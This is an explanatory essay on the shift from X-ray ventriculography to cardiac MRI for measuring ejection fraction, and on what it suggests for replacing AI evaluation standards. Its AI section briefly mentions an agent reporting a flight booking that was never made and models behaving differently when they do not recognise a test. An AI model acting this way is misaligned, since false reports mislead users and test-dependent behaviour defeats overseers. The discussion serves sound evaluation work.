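# Replacing a gold-standard measurement: from ventriculography to cardiac MRI, and what it suggests for changing AI evaluation standards

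## Ejection fraction, reference standards and AI evaluations

Ejection fraction is the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pumps out in one beat. Cardiologists once checked other ways of measuring it against ventriculography, an X-ray film of the chamber, and now check them against cardiac MRI (magnetic resonance imaging of the beating heart). Although MRI was better, its readings were not interchangeable with the older ones, and doctors kept using treatment thresholds that came from older methods.

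People who evaluate AI models replace their standard tests much more often than cardiologists do, because a test becomes too easy for the models or because somebody finds a fault in it. Each time, they have to decide how far to rely on the old scores and what to do with any rule based on them. The cardiac case is useful to reason from because it took decades and left a long record of paired measurements, though differences between hearts and AI models limit the comparison.

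### Measuring the left ventricle

The calculation requires two volumes. End-diastolic volume (EDV) is the amount of blood in the ventricle at its fullest, just before it contracts, and end-systolic volume (ESV) is the amount left after it contracts.

Ejection fraction = (EDV − ESV) ÷ EDV

*Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance reference values ("normal values")* (Kawel-Boehm, Hetzel and colleagues, 2025) pooled MRI studies of healthy adults. The average man's ventricle held 147 ml when full and 51 ml after contracting, so it ejected 96 ml, an ejection fraction of 65% (96 ÷ 147). (The paper's own average for men is 66%, because averaging individual ejection fractions can give a different result from dividing average volumes.) A hypothetical failing heart that holds 240 ml when full and 144 ml after contracting also ejects 96 ml, but its ejection fraction is 40%. *Left Ventricular Ejection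 Fraction in Heart Failure* (Freire and Vaz da Silva, 2026) describes this as a common course of disease, in which a damaged ventricle enlarges and maintains its output per beat while its ejection fraction falls.

Cardiologists have had five main ways of getting the number:

- In X-ray ventriculography a doctor injects contrast dye through a catheter, films the chamber and converts its outline into a volume with a formula that assumes a shape.
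- In radionuclide ventriculography a radioactive tracer labels the patient's red blood cells, and the ratio comes from radiation counts over the full and the emptied ventricle, with no volume formula at all.
- Echocardiography is ultrasound: the reader usually traces the chamber's inner border in two views, and software builds a volume from a pile of disks.
- Gated SPECT (single-photon emission computed tomography, timed to the heartbeat) images a tracer in the heart muscle, and software finds the cavity inside it.
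- Cardiac MRI produces a stack of slices, usually 8 to 12; the reader traces the cavity on each and adds up the volumes.

These modalities work on different physical principles, so there is no reason to expect identical results from them. Even within MRI, the result depends on whether the reader counts the ridges and small muscles on the ventricle's inner surface as wall or as part of the blood pool. For healthy men, Kawel-Boehm and colleagues give the 66% just quoted when these structures count as wall and 64% when they count as blood pool. The two averages come from partly different studies, but the review *Measuring Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* cites a study that applied both conventions and also found a gap of about two points.

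### Correlation and agreement

*Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) addresses how to compare two such methods when the true value is unknown. The paper distinguishes this problem from calibration, in which an investigator measures known quantities and sees how far off the instrument is. With two imperfect methods, an investigator can only ask how far apart the readings are likely to be and whether a gap of that size would matter to a patient. Bland and Altman subtract one reading from the other for each subject and study the differences. The ten patients below are invented.

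| Patient | Old method (%) | New method (%) | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 25 | +3 |
| 2 | 28 | 23 | −5 |
| 3 | 31 | 40 | +9 |
| 4 | 36 | 32 | −4 |
| 5 | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| 6 | 47 | 54 | +7 |
| 7 | 52 | 46 | −6 |
| 8 | 57 | 58 | +1 |
| 9 | 61 | 71 | +10 |
| 10 | 66 | 69 | +3 |

The average difference, or bias, is +2 points, so the new method reads slightly high. The standard deviation of the differences, which measures their scatter, is 5.7 points. The limits of agreement are the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, here 2 ± 11, or about −9 to +13. If the differences follow a bell curve and stay roughly the same size across the range, the new reading will be between 9 points below and 13 points above the old one for about 95% of patients.

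The correlation coefficient for the same ten pairs is 0.94, but a high correlation doesn't show that the two methods agree. It shows only that the points lie close to a straight line, which can have any slope except zero. In Bland and Altman's example, a scale that reads half of what a pair of calipers reads correlates perfectly with the calipers, though no two readings agree. Correlation also increases with the variety of the sample. For patients 3 to 7 in the table, it drops to 0.68, although the two methods disagree about these patients about as much as they do about the rest. Including the very sick and very healthy patients raised the correlation, although nobody was in doubt about those patients.

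They also showed this with real instruments. Bland measured 17 colleagues and relatives with two peak-flow meters, which record how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was again 0.94, but the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to +76 litres a minute. A gap of 10 would not have affected treatment, but they judged gaps of nearly 80 unacceptable.

This affects treatment decisions, as the middle of the table shows. Suppose doctors treat everyone with an ejection fraction below 50%. Each method selects six of the ten patients, but the old one includes patient 6 and leaves out patient 7, while the new one does the opposite. With a cut-off of 35%, the methods disagree about patients 3 and 4 in the same way. Subtracting the two points of bias from every new reading changes none of these four decisions. Bias is easy to correct once it has been measured, but scatter remains and changes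 who is treated near a threshold. A hospital that looked only at the number of patients selected would not notice.

Two methods are interchangeable when the limits of agreement are narrow enough that clinicians could use either reading for the same decision. The acceptable width depends on the decision, and Bland and Altman advise setting it before collecting data. In their example of two methods of measuring oxygen in the blood, limits of −2.0 and +2.8 percentage points were narrow enough. The limits are estimates, so with only ten patients, the upper limit of +13 in the invented table could plausibly be anything from +6 to +20.

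They also point out that if repeated readings by the old method vary a good deal on the same person, even a perfect new method will disagree with it. Poor agreement therefore doesn't show which instrument is wrong. Their approach has become routine in medicine. The systematic review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* found it in 85% of the agreement studies it covered.

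### What a reference standard is for

A reference standard, informally called a gold standard, is the measurement people use to judge other measurements. The term covers three jobs, and one instrument need not do them all.

The most obvious requirement for a reference standard is that it come closest to the truth. For ejection fraction, MRI has the best claim, because its slices cover the whole chamber and the reader doesn't have to assume a shape. Scatteia, Silverio and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invasive Assessment of Left Ventricle Ejection Fraction*, call it the current gold standard, as does *Practical guidance for echocardiography for cancer therapy-related cardiac dysfunction* (2026). An older review, *Measuring Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, held that no method was universally accepted, and remarked that researchers often substitute consistency between readers for accuracy.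 It also reported that radionuclide ventriculography varies least of all the methods. But substituting consistency for accuracy is risky, because a method can repeat the same error very consistently.

A reference standard should also give everyone a common scale, so that 45% means the same thing in every hospital, but ejection fraction has a poor record on this. According to *Measuring Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, an ejection fraction of 45% by gated SPECT may be normal in one laboratory and abnormal in another that uses different software. MRI's accuracy has not solved the problem. *Variation in left ventricular cardiac magnetic resonance normal reference ranges*, a systematic review, calls MRI the reference test but reports a lack of consensus on its normal values. A common scale depends on how many people use an instrument and whether they use it the same way. Echocardiography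 is much more widely used because it is cheap and portable, and the normal values that Freire and Vaz da Silva quote from current recommendations are for two-dimensional echocardiography.

The ejection-fraction thresholds used to make decisions came largely from clinical trials. Freire and Vaz da Silva trace the practice to SOLVD, a 1992 heart-failure trial that admitted patients by ejection fraction; later trials did the same with varying cut-offs, none of which marked a physiological boundary. Treatment guidelines then adopted the trials' categories. Until this summer, European guidelines recognised a middle class of heart failure, with ejection fractions of 41–49%. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) has now abolished that class in favour of a single cut-off at 50%. Marianna Adamo, who co-chaired the task force, explained that the class originated in trial eligibility criteria.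 Two months earlier, an international consensus document had gone further and moved away from fixed numerical thresholds, partly because they took too little account of differences between imaging modalities, according to the summary by Mills and Singh (2026), *Top Things to Know*.

Even when a new method is more accurate, the old method's common scale and thresholds may not carry over to it. If a trial finds that a drug helps patients whose ejection fraction was 40% or less by the methods its hospitals used, the finding applies to the patients those methods selected. A more accurate instrument with the same cut-off selects a somewhat different group, and nobody has tested the drug on exactly that group. Swapping a few borderline patients will probably often make little difference, particularly if the cut-off was chosen for convenience and the drug's benefit changes gradually with ejection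 fraction. But that depends on how the benefit varies near the threshold, which needs separate evidence because showing that the new scanner is accurate doesn't establish it.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives a model some input and scores the output. The vocabulary in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is close to general usage. A task has defined inputs and a criterion of success, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For work that takes many steps, a scaffold (also "harness") is the software that gives the model tools and runs it through the task. A grader scores the result and may be a piece of code, another model or a person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes human grading as "gold standard quality" and recommends using it to calibrate model graders.

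Each of these parts can change the score. A grader may check the record of what the model wrote or the actual result, and the two can differ. A booking agent, for example, can report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Graders also mark good work wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task as written because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The same model may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it succeeds three times in four, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three tries 98% of the time but on all three only 42% of the time.

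The scaffold is the part of an evaluation that outsiders most easily forget. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) shows how much it can change a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Under the organisation's standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. Its best score rose to 99.9% under a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. No fixed correction would convert one scaffold's scores into the other's, because the gap varied across the six levels of reasoning effort tested, from 36 points at the highest to 80 at "low". Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the standard scaffold, but all exceeded 96% under the other, where the test is saturated and hardly separates the six settings.

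*Measuring Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* cites a study in which different programs processed identical SPECT data from healthy people and returned average ejection fractions ranging from 53.2% to 60.6%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and it recommends testing models with the settings OpenAI's customers use. ARC Prize keeps its standard scaffold so that all developers' models face the same conditions, and it now publishes both results with labels. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but the two positions are compatible because they address different purposes of a standard. OpenAI's argument concerns what the model can really do, while ARC Prize's concerns a common scale. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in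 *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, draw a similar distinction based on experimental design. If two models score 62 and 58 under a shared scaffold, the difference supports a comparison of the models under those conditions. If each developer has tuned its own scaffold, the scores compare whole systems, and the difference may be due to the software around the model.

All this concerns capability, or what a model can do. A safety property is how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users or stays within the permissions they gave it. Developers report the two separately, though they sometimes mention both together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced that model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned", but the model's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, supports only the claim about intelligence. The score doesn't show whether the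 model would break into a system without permission, which matters more when a model is so skilled at hacking.

Capabilities and tendencies also need different evidence. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, whereas a failure may only mean that the scaffold was poor, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tendency is a rate that depends on the circumstances. If a model deceives nobody in 100 independent trials, its true rate of deception in similar situations could still be nearly 3%, at 95% confidence. The trials give no such bound for situations the testers left out, or for those the model does not treat as a test.

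## How X-ray ventriculography became the standard

A plain chest X-ray shows the outline of the heart but not the chambers inside it, because blood and muscle absorb X-rays about equally. Once contrast dye makes the blood in the left ventricle visible, a reader can trace the edge of the chamber on the film, first when the chamber is fullest and again after it contracts. The hard part is getting a volume from a flat outline.

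According to the critical review *Cardiology without ejection fraction* (2025), Bardeen calculated the ratio of ejected to filled volume as early as 1918, in a paper on measuring the heart by X-ray. In 1958 Chapman, Baker and Reynolds described a way of filming the ventricle from two directions at once, which they found "rather complicated and time-consuming" but thought might eventually help with diagnosis. H. Arvidsson published work the same year on volume changes in the left atrium, the chamber that feeds the ventricle. In 1960 Dodge, Sandler and colleagues in Seattle published *The use of biplane angiocardiography for the measurement of left ventricular volume*. "Biplane" means two views, here from the front and from the side. Later researchers called the two-view calculation the Dodge method.

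### The area-length method

A single film contains no information about depth, so the method supplies it by assuming a shape. It treats the ventricle as an ellipsoid, roughly a rugby ball, with a long axis L and a circular cross-section of diameter D. The volume of such a body is

V = (π/6) × L × D²

The reader could measure D with a ruler, but a real ventricle varies in width along its length and the answer would depend on where the ruler lay. The area-length method uses the whole outline instead. The reader traces the area A, measures L, and infers D. If the outline is an ellipse, then A = (π/4) × L × D, so D = 4A/(πL). Putting that into the first formula gives

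V = (π/6) × L × (4A/πL)² = 8A²/(3πL)

Since 8/(3π) is about 0.85, the formula often appears as 0.85 × A²/L. Medical students applied this version to ultrasound images in *Image quality to estimate ventricular ejection fraction by last year medical students*. With two views, the reader infers a short axis from each and replaces D² with their product, which allows for an oval cross-section.

Here is an invented patient filmed in one view:

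| | Filled | Contracted |
|---|---|---|
| Traced area A | 40 cm² | 25 cm² |
| Length L | 9 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Inferred short axis D | 5.7 cm | 4.2 cm |
| Volume V | 151 ml | 71 ml |

The ventricle ejects 80 ml of its 151, an ejection fraction of 53%.

Because the formula squares the area, a small tracing error produces a larger percentage error in the volume. If the reader draws the filled outline 5% too large, at 42 cm², the volume becomes 166 ml, about 10% too high, and the ejection fraction rises to 57%. If the reader makes the same error only on the contracted outline, the ejection fraction falls to 48%. The edge of the contracted chamber is often harder to draw.

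Errors that change both outlines by the same proportion don't affect the ejection fraction. X-rays spread out from a point, so the picture on the film is larger than the heart, and the laboratory has to correct for this by filming a grid of known size. If the correction is out by 5% in length, every volume is out by about 16%, but the ejection fraction is still 53%. This is a large part of the measure's appeal. *Left ventricular volume regulation in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* points out that it can be calculated without calibrated volumes and that body size doesn't matter. But *Cardiology without ejection fraction* warns that when errors in the volumes cancel out in the ejection fraction, two imaging methods can appear to agree better than they do.

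Some laboratories that had not worked out their magnification compared only the two areas. For the invented patient, that gives 1 − 25/40, or 37.5%, instead of 53%. Among 538 patients from three catheterisation laboratories, this shortcut consistently gave lower values than the volume method. Not knowing the magnification did not justify the shortcut, because magnification also cancels out of the ratio of volumes.

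### Checking the method against known volumes

Volume measurements could be calibrated in Bland and Altman's sense, that is, checked against known values rather than only compared with another method. A dead heart holds still, so an investigator can fill it with a measured quantity or make a cast of the cavity. Sanmarco and Bartle (1966) made casts from 21 dog hearts, took 50 biplane observations, and measured the true volumes by water displacement. They calculated each volume using six geometrical models, including the ellipsoid. All six correlated well with the true volumes and had small errors, so the choice of shape made little difference for these hearts.

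Tests on human hearts were also encouraging. Rackley, Dodge and colleagues (1964), in *A Method for Determining Left Ventricular Mass in Man*, filled the ventricles of 23 postmortem hearts with known volumes of contrast material, between 80 and 300 ml, and X-rayed them from two sides. They mainly wanted to measure the weight of the muscle, which they calculated with a standard error of 23 g for ventricles weighing 121 to 453 g. Greene and colleagues tested the simpler one-view method on moving film. One-view volumes correlated well with two-view volumes but were systematically somewhat larger than those from autopsy hearts filled with barium paste.

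One reason for readings on the high side is anatomical. Dye flows around the ridges and small muscles inside the ventricle, so a smooth line drawn around the dye encloses some muscle and counts it as blood. Researchers dealt with this, and with the irregular shape of the cavity, by regression: they plotted calculated volumes against better ones, fitted a straight line, and used the line to correct later readings. One equation for single-view cine film, fitted to biplane volumes, was

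corrected volume = 0.788 × calculated volume + 8.4 ml

For the invented patient, the corrected volumes are 127 and 64 ml, and the ejection fraction drops from 53% to just under 50%. Multiplying both volumes by 0.788 doesn't change the ejection fraction, but adding 8.4 ml to each lowers it, because that fixed amount is a larger share of the smaller volume. Applying a correction could therefore be enough to move a patient across a 50% threshold. Although the correlation behind this equation was 0.97, the standard error was 29 ml, and the correction did not remove that scatter.

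Hermann and Bartle (1968), in *Left Ventricular Volumes by Angiocardiography*, calculated equations of this kind from 66 patients so that hospitals with single-view equipment could make better use of it. This was an early bridging study, in which investigators measure the same subjects with two instruments to learn how the results relate. But such an equation comes from particular equipment and patients. Rogers, Smith and colleagues (1979), in *Effect of filming projection and interobserver variability on angiographic biplane left ventricular volume determination*, noted that laboratories commonly filmed at oblique angles but applied a formula designed for front and side views, with limited justification. They tested this practice on 21 patients and four models of known volume. *Left ventricular regression equations from single plane cine and digital X-ray ventriculograms* (1996) examined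 whether the equations of the late 1960s and 1970s, which doctors had continued to use, still held after 20 to 30 years of changes in X-ray technology.

Casts could be used to check volumes but not ejection fractions, because a cast doesn't beat. Nobody knew the true ejection fraction of a beating heart, so the closest available check was on the amount of blood ejected. Dodge, Hay and Sandler compared X-ray stroke volumes (the blood pumped per beat) in 14 people with values from two established methods. The Fick method calculates blood flow from the body's oxygen use and the oxygen content of blood entering and leaving the lungs. Indicator dilution calculates it from how much a known dose of dye is diluted in the bloodstream. The X-ray values agreed closely with those from the established methods. The investigators had reasonably excluded people with irregular heartbeats or leaking valves,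 since a leak sends blood backwards and the X-ray method counts that blood as ejected. Still, a correct stroke volume doesn't guarantee a correct ejection fraction. If both of the invented patient's volumes were 30 ml too high, the stroke volume would still be 80 ml, but the ejection fraction would come out at 44%.

A rival method, indicator washout, gave much lower results. It measures how much of a tracer placed in the ventricle is washed out by each beat, and it requires no assumption about the ventricle's shape. Folse and Braunwald used it in 1962 and found that normal ventricles ejected an average of 37% of their contents per beat and impaired ones 16%. Bartle and Sanmarco (1966), in *Measurement of Left Ventricular Volume by Biplane Angiocardiography and Indicator-Washout Techniques*, compared the two methods in dogs and got an average of 53% from X-rays and 27% from washout. Washout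 depends on the tracer mixing evenly with the blood in the chamber, which is hard to ensure. Modern MRI averages of around 65% in healthy adults suggest that the washout figures were much too low. In the 1960s the casts were the better evidence, because they showed that X-ray volumes, at least, were about right.

### Hearts that are not ellipsoids

The shape assumption is least reliable in the patients who most need the measurement. A heart attack (infarction) kills part of the wall, which may then stop moving, or thin and bulge. If the damage is on a side the film doesn't show, the outline can look nearly normal.

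Suppose that in the invented patient the visible short axis shrinks from 5.7 to 4.2 cm as before, but a dead wall keeps the hidden one at 5.7 cm. The contracted volume is then 94 ml instead of 71, and the true ejection fraction is 37.5%. The one-view film would still give 53%. (The areas-only shortcut happens to be right for this patient, because leaving out the third dimension amounts to assuming that it never shrinks.)

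For *Comparison of biplane and single plane left ventriculograms in patients with coronary artery disease*, Cohn, Gorlin and colleagues (1974) filmed the hearts of 50 patients with coronary disease and 10 people with normal hearts in two oblique views. In the normal hearts, the short axes in the two views agreed well, and so did the volumes and ejection fractions calculated from one view and from two. The agreement was weaker in the coronary patients, especially where parts of the wall moved abnormally, and Cohn and colleagues thought this was probably because the ventricle had lost its symmetry. They recommended using two views, especially for patients with a previous infarction or an enlarged ventricle.

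A second view helps, but two outlines still don't describe the ventricle's whole surface. Abe, Honda and colleagues (2022) found that volumes from the biplane method conflicted with those from other measurement methods in children with repaired tetralogy of Fallot, a congenital heart malformation. They traced some of the biplane method's limitations to the basic principles of its formula, though they described the formula as a widely adopted standard.

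The early tests could not have exposed much of this. They used casts and hearts filled after death, each with one fixed shape, but the ellipsoid fits a living ventricle worst at the end of contraction, when the cavity is small and irregular. A regression equation derived from fairly symmetrical hearts cannot correct the measurement for a lopsided one, because the size of the error depends on where the damage is.

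### From research measurement to routine number

In *Usefulness and limitations of radiographic methods for determining left ventricular volume*, Dodge, Sandler and colleagues (1966) reviewed several ways of calculating volume from X-rays, described one that needed only a front view, and collected normal values for filled volume and ejection fraction from various investigators. By combining volumes with pressures, they could also study the stiffness of the relaxed ventricle (in 176 patients), the ventricle's work and the tension in its wall.

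Ejection fraction was the measurement that spread. Miller and Swan studied 50 people, some with normal left hearts and others whose left ventricles faced excess pressure or volume. In all but one, the ventricle ejected a nearly constant share of its filled volume. Because this share stayed steady under such different loads, a low value stood out as a promising sign of disease. Kerkhof, Díaz-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *La serendipia en torno la fracción de eyección*, credit Miller and Swan with connecting low values to weak heart muscle, and say that this encouraged doctors everywhere to adopt the measure.

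Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the ejection fraction. Freire and Vaz da Silva name Stuart Bartle, in 1966, while Nguyen, Hu and Finn (2021), in *Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Quantification of Structure-Function Relationships in Heart Failure*, say that Kennedy and colleagues first defined the ratio. Elliott, Lane and Gorlin had already used the term "ejection fraction" in a conference abstract in January 1964. Several groups probably arrived at the ratio at about the same time, once X-ray films gave them both volumes needed to calculate it.

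Kerkhof and colleagues are hostile to ejection fraction and argue that the contracted volume alone would serve better. They count more than 75,000 publications that apply ejection fraction and only about a dozen that examine its mathematics. *Cardiology without ejection fraction* adds that no single paper ever fully explained why doctors should rely on it. That seems a fair account of the history, though it underrates the convenience of a number that needs no calibration or adjustment for body size. *Comparison between Videodensitometric and Angiocardiographic Determination of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* describes the measure as widely used to assess heart patients before operations. Many of these patients were having a catheter examination anyway, so filming the ventricle added only one more injection. When radionuclide ventriculography arrived in the 1970s, its developers checked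 it against the X-ray method.

### Practical limits and decline

The extra injection could disturb the heartbeats being measured. *Diagnostic value of parameters derived from planar MUGA for detecting HFpEF* describes a recent example, in which doctors passed a catheter into the left ventricle and injected 30–40 ml of dye at 15 ml a second. That takes between two and three seconds, or a few heartbeats, and adds considerable fluid to a chamber that may hold 150 ml. The catheter and the jet of dye can also trigger premature beats, which begin before the ventricle has filled properly and eject less blood than usual. The beat after a premature one tends to be unusually strong. People reading the images therefore look for a beat without these disturbances, so the result depends on very few heartbeats.

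Chapman, Baker and colleagues recognised these limits early, in *Experiences with a cinefluorographic method for measuring ventricular volume*. Injections and repeated radiation carry some hazard, and the films can cover only a few consecutive beats. Their ideal method would need no injection, pose no risk to the patient, and work for long periods whatever the patient was doing.

Ultrasound and MRI later met much of that description, and doctors came to use ventriculography less. Physician's Weekly reports the decline but gives no figure for it. It says that use varies widely across the United States and within individual hospitals, where the doctor doing the catheterisation usually decides. It also describes a consensus statement in which the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions advised doctors to avoid ventriculography in patients with poor kidney function, a raised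 filling pressure, a suspected clot in the ventricle or heavy previous exposure to radiation. The society still considered the test useful when the ventricle's function is unknown and the result would help decide treatment, but not when the patient has already had an adequate scan of another kind.

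## How cardiac MRI took over as the reference

MRI can image a slice of the body at any angle, so an operator can measure the whole left ventricle slice by slice, including walls that an X-ray film doesn't show.

### Adding up the slices

Bellenger, Francis and colleagues (2000), in *Establishment and Performance of a Magnetic Resonance Cardiac Function Clinic*, describe how they did this for 64 patients with heart failure at the Royal Brompton Hospital in London. The operator took three quick images to find the heart's long axis, which runs from the mitral valve (the ventricle's inlet) to the tip. The scanner filmed the heart in planes at right angles to that axis, starting beside the valve and moving 1 cm towards the tip each time. About ten planes covered the whole ventricle. The patient held their breath for each film, which showed the heartbeat in 16 frames. A reader of the images then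 picked the frames in which the ventricle was fullest and emptiest and traced its inner edge in every plane.

The volume of a slice is its traced area multiplied by the distance from one slice to the next. The volume of the ventricle is the sum:

V = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) × h

Here h is the slice thickness plus any gap between slices. Suppose an operator scans the invented patient with a dead wall on the side that the X-ray film missed, using slices 1 cm apart:

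| Slice, from valve to tip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled, area in cm² | 22 | 24 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 17 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 151 ml |
| Contracted, area in cm² | – | 15 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 94 ml |

The ventricle ejects 57 of its 151 ml, an ejection fraction of 38%. The one-view film gave 53% for the same heart. With slices, the reader traces the dead wall directly. The only remaining assumption about shape is that the chamber doesn't change much within the thickness of one slice.

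The first slice has no area in the contracted row because the base of the heart moves towards the tip as it contracts. A plane that cut through the ventricle when it was full now cuts through the atrium, and the person reading the scan has to notice this and leave the slice out. *Measuring Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* cites a study by Karamitsos and colleagues in which including one slice too many at this end added 10 ml to the contracted volume on average, and including one too few subtracted 6 ml. For the invented patient, those errors would change the ejection fraction from 38% to 31% and 42% respectively. The scanner may also image one part of the ventricle twice and miss another if the patient holds their breath at a different depth for each film.

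### Tests on model hearts

A model that beats has an ejection fraction, which the casts of the 1960s did not. *Cardiac ejection fraction* (1992) describes a beating phantom, a flexible, fluid-filled model of both ventricles. The investigators could calculate its true ejection fraction from the volume of fluid. They set the phantom to three ejection fractions and measured each one three times with each of three methods.

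| Method | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Cine MRI (nine slices, each 1 cm thick) | 4.4% to 8.5% |
| Radionuclide ventriculography | 7.1% to 22.4% |
| X-ray ventriculography, one view | 7.9% to 60.1% |

These are percentages of the true value, so a 60% error on an ejection fraction of 20% would be 12 points. X-ray ventriculography did worst at the smallest ejection fraction, and low ejection fractions are the ones that lead to treatment. The error was largest there partly because a ventricle that ejects little has nearly the same volume before and after contracting, so a small error in either volume is large compared with the difference. If a ventricle holds 200 ml when full and 160 ml after contracting, its ejection fraction is 20%, but a reader who draws the contracted volume 5% too large gets 16%.

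Most of MRI's advantage in this comparison came from adding up slices without assuming a shape for the ventricle, not from clearer pictures. A second phantom study from the same year, *Magnetic resonance imaging—cardiac ejection fraction measurements* (1992), supports this because it applied several methods of calculation to MRI itself. Area-length formulas, using one view or two, gave average errors as high as 59%. Adding up slices was significantly more accurate, with average errors of only 5% to 10% even when the investigators skipped every other slice, which halves the scanning time.

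This is the best evidence for MRI's accuracy because the investigators knew the right answer, but the conditions were easy. A phantom doesn't need to hold its breath and has no irregular heartbeat. The model in the three-way comparison also imitated a normal heart, so the comparison did not test how well any of the methods would work on a heart with a bulging or motionless wall.

### Repeating the scan

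Bellenger and colleagues scanned six of their patients again within a week. The second ejection fraction differed from the first by an average of 0.8 points, and the standard deviation of the differences was 2.4 points. About 95% of repeat scans should therefore fall within roughly five points of the first, though six patients is a very small sample. The standard deviation was larger, at 3.5 points, when a second person traced the same images for ten patients.

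Repeatability affects how many patients a drug trial needs. Suppose investigators scan everyone before and after treatment and compare the average change in a treated group with that in an untreated one. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, each group needs about

n = 21 × s² ÷ d²

patients, where s is the standard deviation of the change in one patient. If s is 2.4 and d is 3, the answer is 14 per group. If s is twice as large, it is 54, because the number rises with the square of s. (Real trials need more, since patients also respond differently to the same drug.) When investigators scanned 60 people twice by MRI and twice by two-dimensional ultrasound, they calculated that MRI would reduce the size of a trial by 55% to 93%.

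A saving of that size gives researchers a good reason to use MRI whether or not it is accurate. If a method reads three points too high on every scan, the error disappears when they subtract the first reading from the second.

### MRI and ventriculography in the same patients

The first comparisons in patients used X-ray ventriculography as the reference. In *Determination of left ventricular volumes and ejection fraction* (1987), Dilworth, Aisen and colleagues tested MRI's capabilities by scanning 24 patients within 48 hours of a one-view ventriculogram. In *Determination of cardiac ejection fraction and left ventricular volume* (1993), Matsumura, Nakase and colleagues still assessed the accuracy of a fast MRI technique in 28 patients by comparing it with X-ray images.

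By then the order of rank was in doubt. *Assessment of left ventricular volumes by magnetic resonance* (1992) concluded that MRI and the standard methods gave information of similar value about ejection fraction, but that for volumes both MRI and radionuclide imaging were superior to one-view ventriculography and two-dimensional ultrasound. The same year Higgins (1992) gave an editorial on MRI the title *Which standard has the gold?*

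Twenty years later, Li, Lossnitzer and colleagues (2012) used MRI as the gold standard for judging ventriculography in *Comparison of left ventricular volumes and ejection fraction by monoplane cineventriculography*, a retrospective study of 72 patients who had had ventriculography, ultrasound and MRI. One-view ventriculography gave smaller volumes for the contracted ventricle than MRI did, and therefore higher ejection fractions. Its correlation with MRI was 0.78, compared with 0.89 for ultrasound, which gave lower readings than MRI. Li and colleagues described the methods as "not interchangeable" but reliable enough for routine use.

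A smaller study, *Head-to-head comparison of left ventricular function assessment with 64-row computed tomography* (2012), used two-view ventriculography in a comparison planned in advance. In its 36 patients, the average ejection fraction was 59.5% by ventriculography and 55.6% by MRI. The scatter was more serious than this bias, with limits of agreement about 20 points either side of the average difference. For a patient with an MRI reading of 45%, the ventriculogram could plausibly read anywhere from 29% to 69%. The limits for CT (computed tomography, an X-ray method that also produces slices) were 14 points either side.

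*Accuracy of cardiac CT, radionucleotide and invasive ventriculography, two- and three-dimensional echocardiography* (Pickett, Cheezum and colleagues, 2015) pooled 174 studies with 7,047 patients, again with MRI as the gold standard. CT and three-dimensional ultrasound agreed with MRI best. X-ray ventriculography, radionuclide ventriculography and gated SPECT had wider limits of agreement, and two-dimensional ultrasound had the widest, from 13.3 points below MRI to 12.1 above. Its average difference from MRI was therefore less than a point, so someone who looked only at averages would have thought it an excellent substitute.

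### Judging a new standard by the old one

These later comparisons show that ventriculography and MRI disagree, but they can't show that ventriculography is the one at fault. If the errors of two methods are unrelated, the standard deviation of the differences between them is

√(s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of each method's own errors. If the old method's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points and the new method's 2, the result is 6.3. It is also 6.3 if the old method's errors are 2 and the new one's are 6. Whoever chooses the reference standard decides, before seeing any data, which method will get the blame.

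This puts a better test at a disadvantage while the old one is the reference. Suppose the old test misclassifies 20 patients out of 200. A perfect new test will contradict it in those 20 cases and score 90%, while a test that copies all the old one's mistakes will score 100%. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) points out that an apparent false positive may be a real case that the old test missed, and an apparent false negative may be a patient who never had the disease. The same problem remains when MRI becomes the reference, except that it then favors MRI.

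In *When should a new test become the current reference standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) compare the consequences of using each test instead of estimating accuracy, which would require a perfect reference standard. Patients on whom the two tests agree would get the same treatment either way, so investigators need to examine only those on whom the tests disagree. To settle these cases, the paper proposes a "fair umpire", further evidence that can tell sick people from healthy ones, at least roughly, and doesn't favour either test. This evidence may be what later happens to the patients, how they respond to treatment, whether they were exposed to a known cause of the disease, or the result of another test.

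Suppose 500 people have both a ventriculogram and an MRI scan, and the methods disagree about 60 of them. Thirty have a low ejection fraction only by MRI, and the other 30 only by ventriculography. Five years later, 12 of the first group and 5 of the second have died. Death is a poor test of ejection fraction, since people with weak hearts may survive for years and people with strong ones may die of other things. But these faults affect both groups equally, so the difference in deaths is evidence for MRI. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because a gap this size is at the edge of what chance could produce, and getting it took 500 patients, while Li and colleagues had 72.

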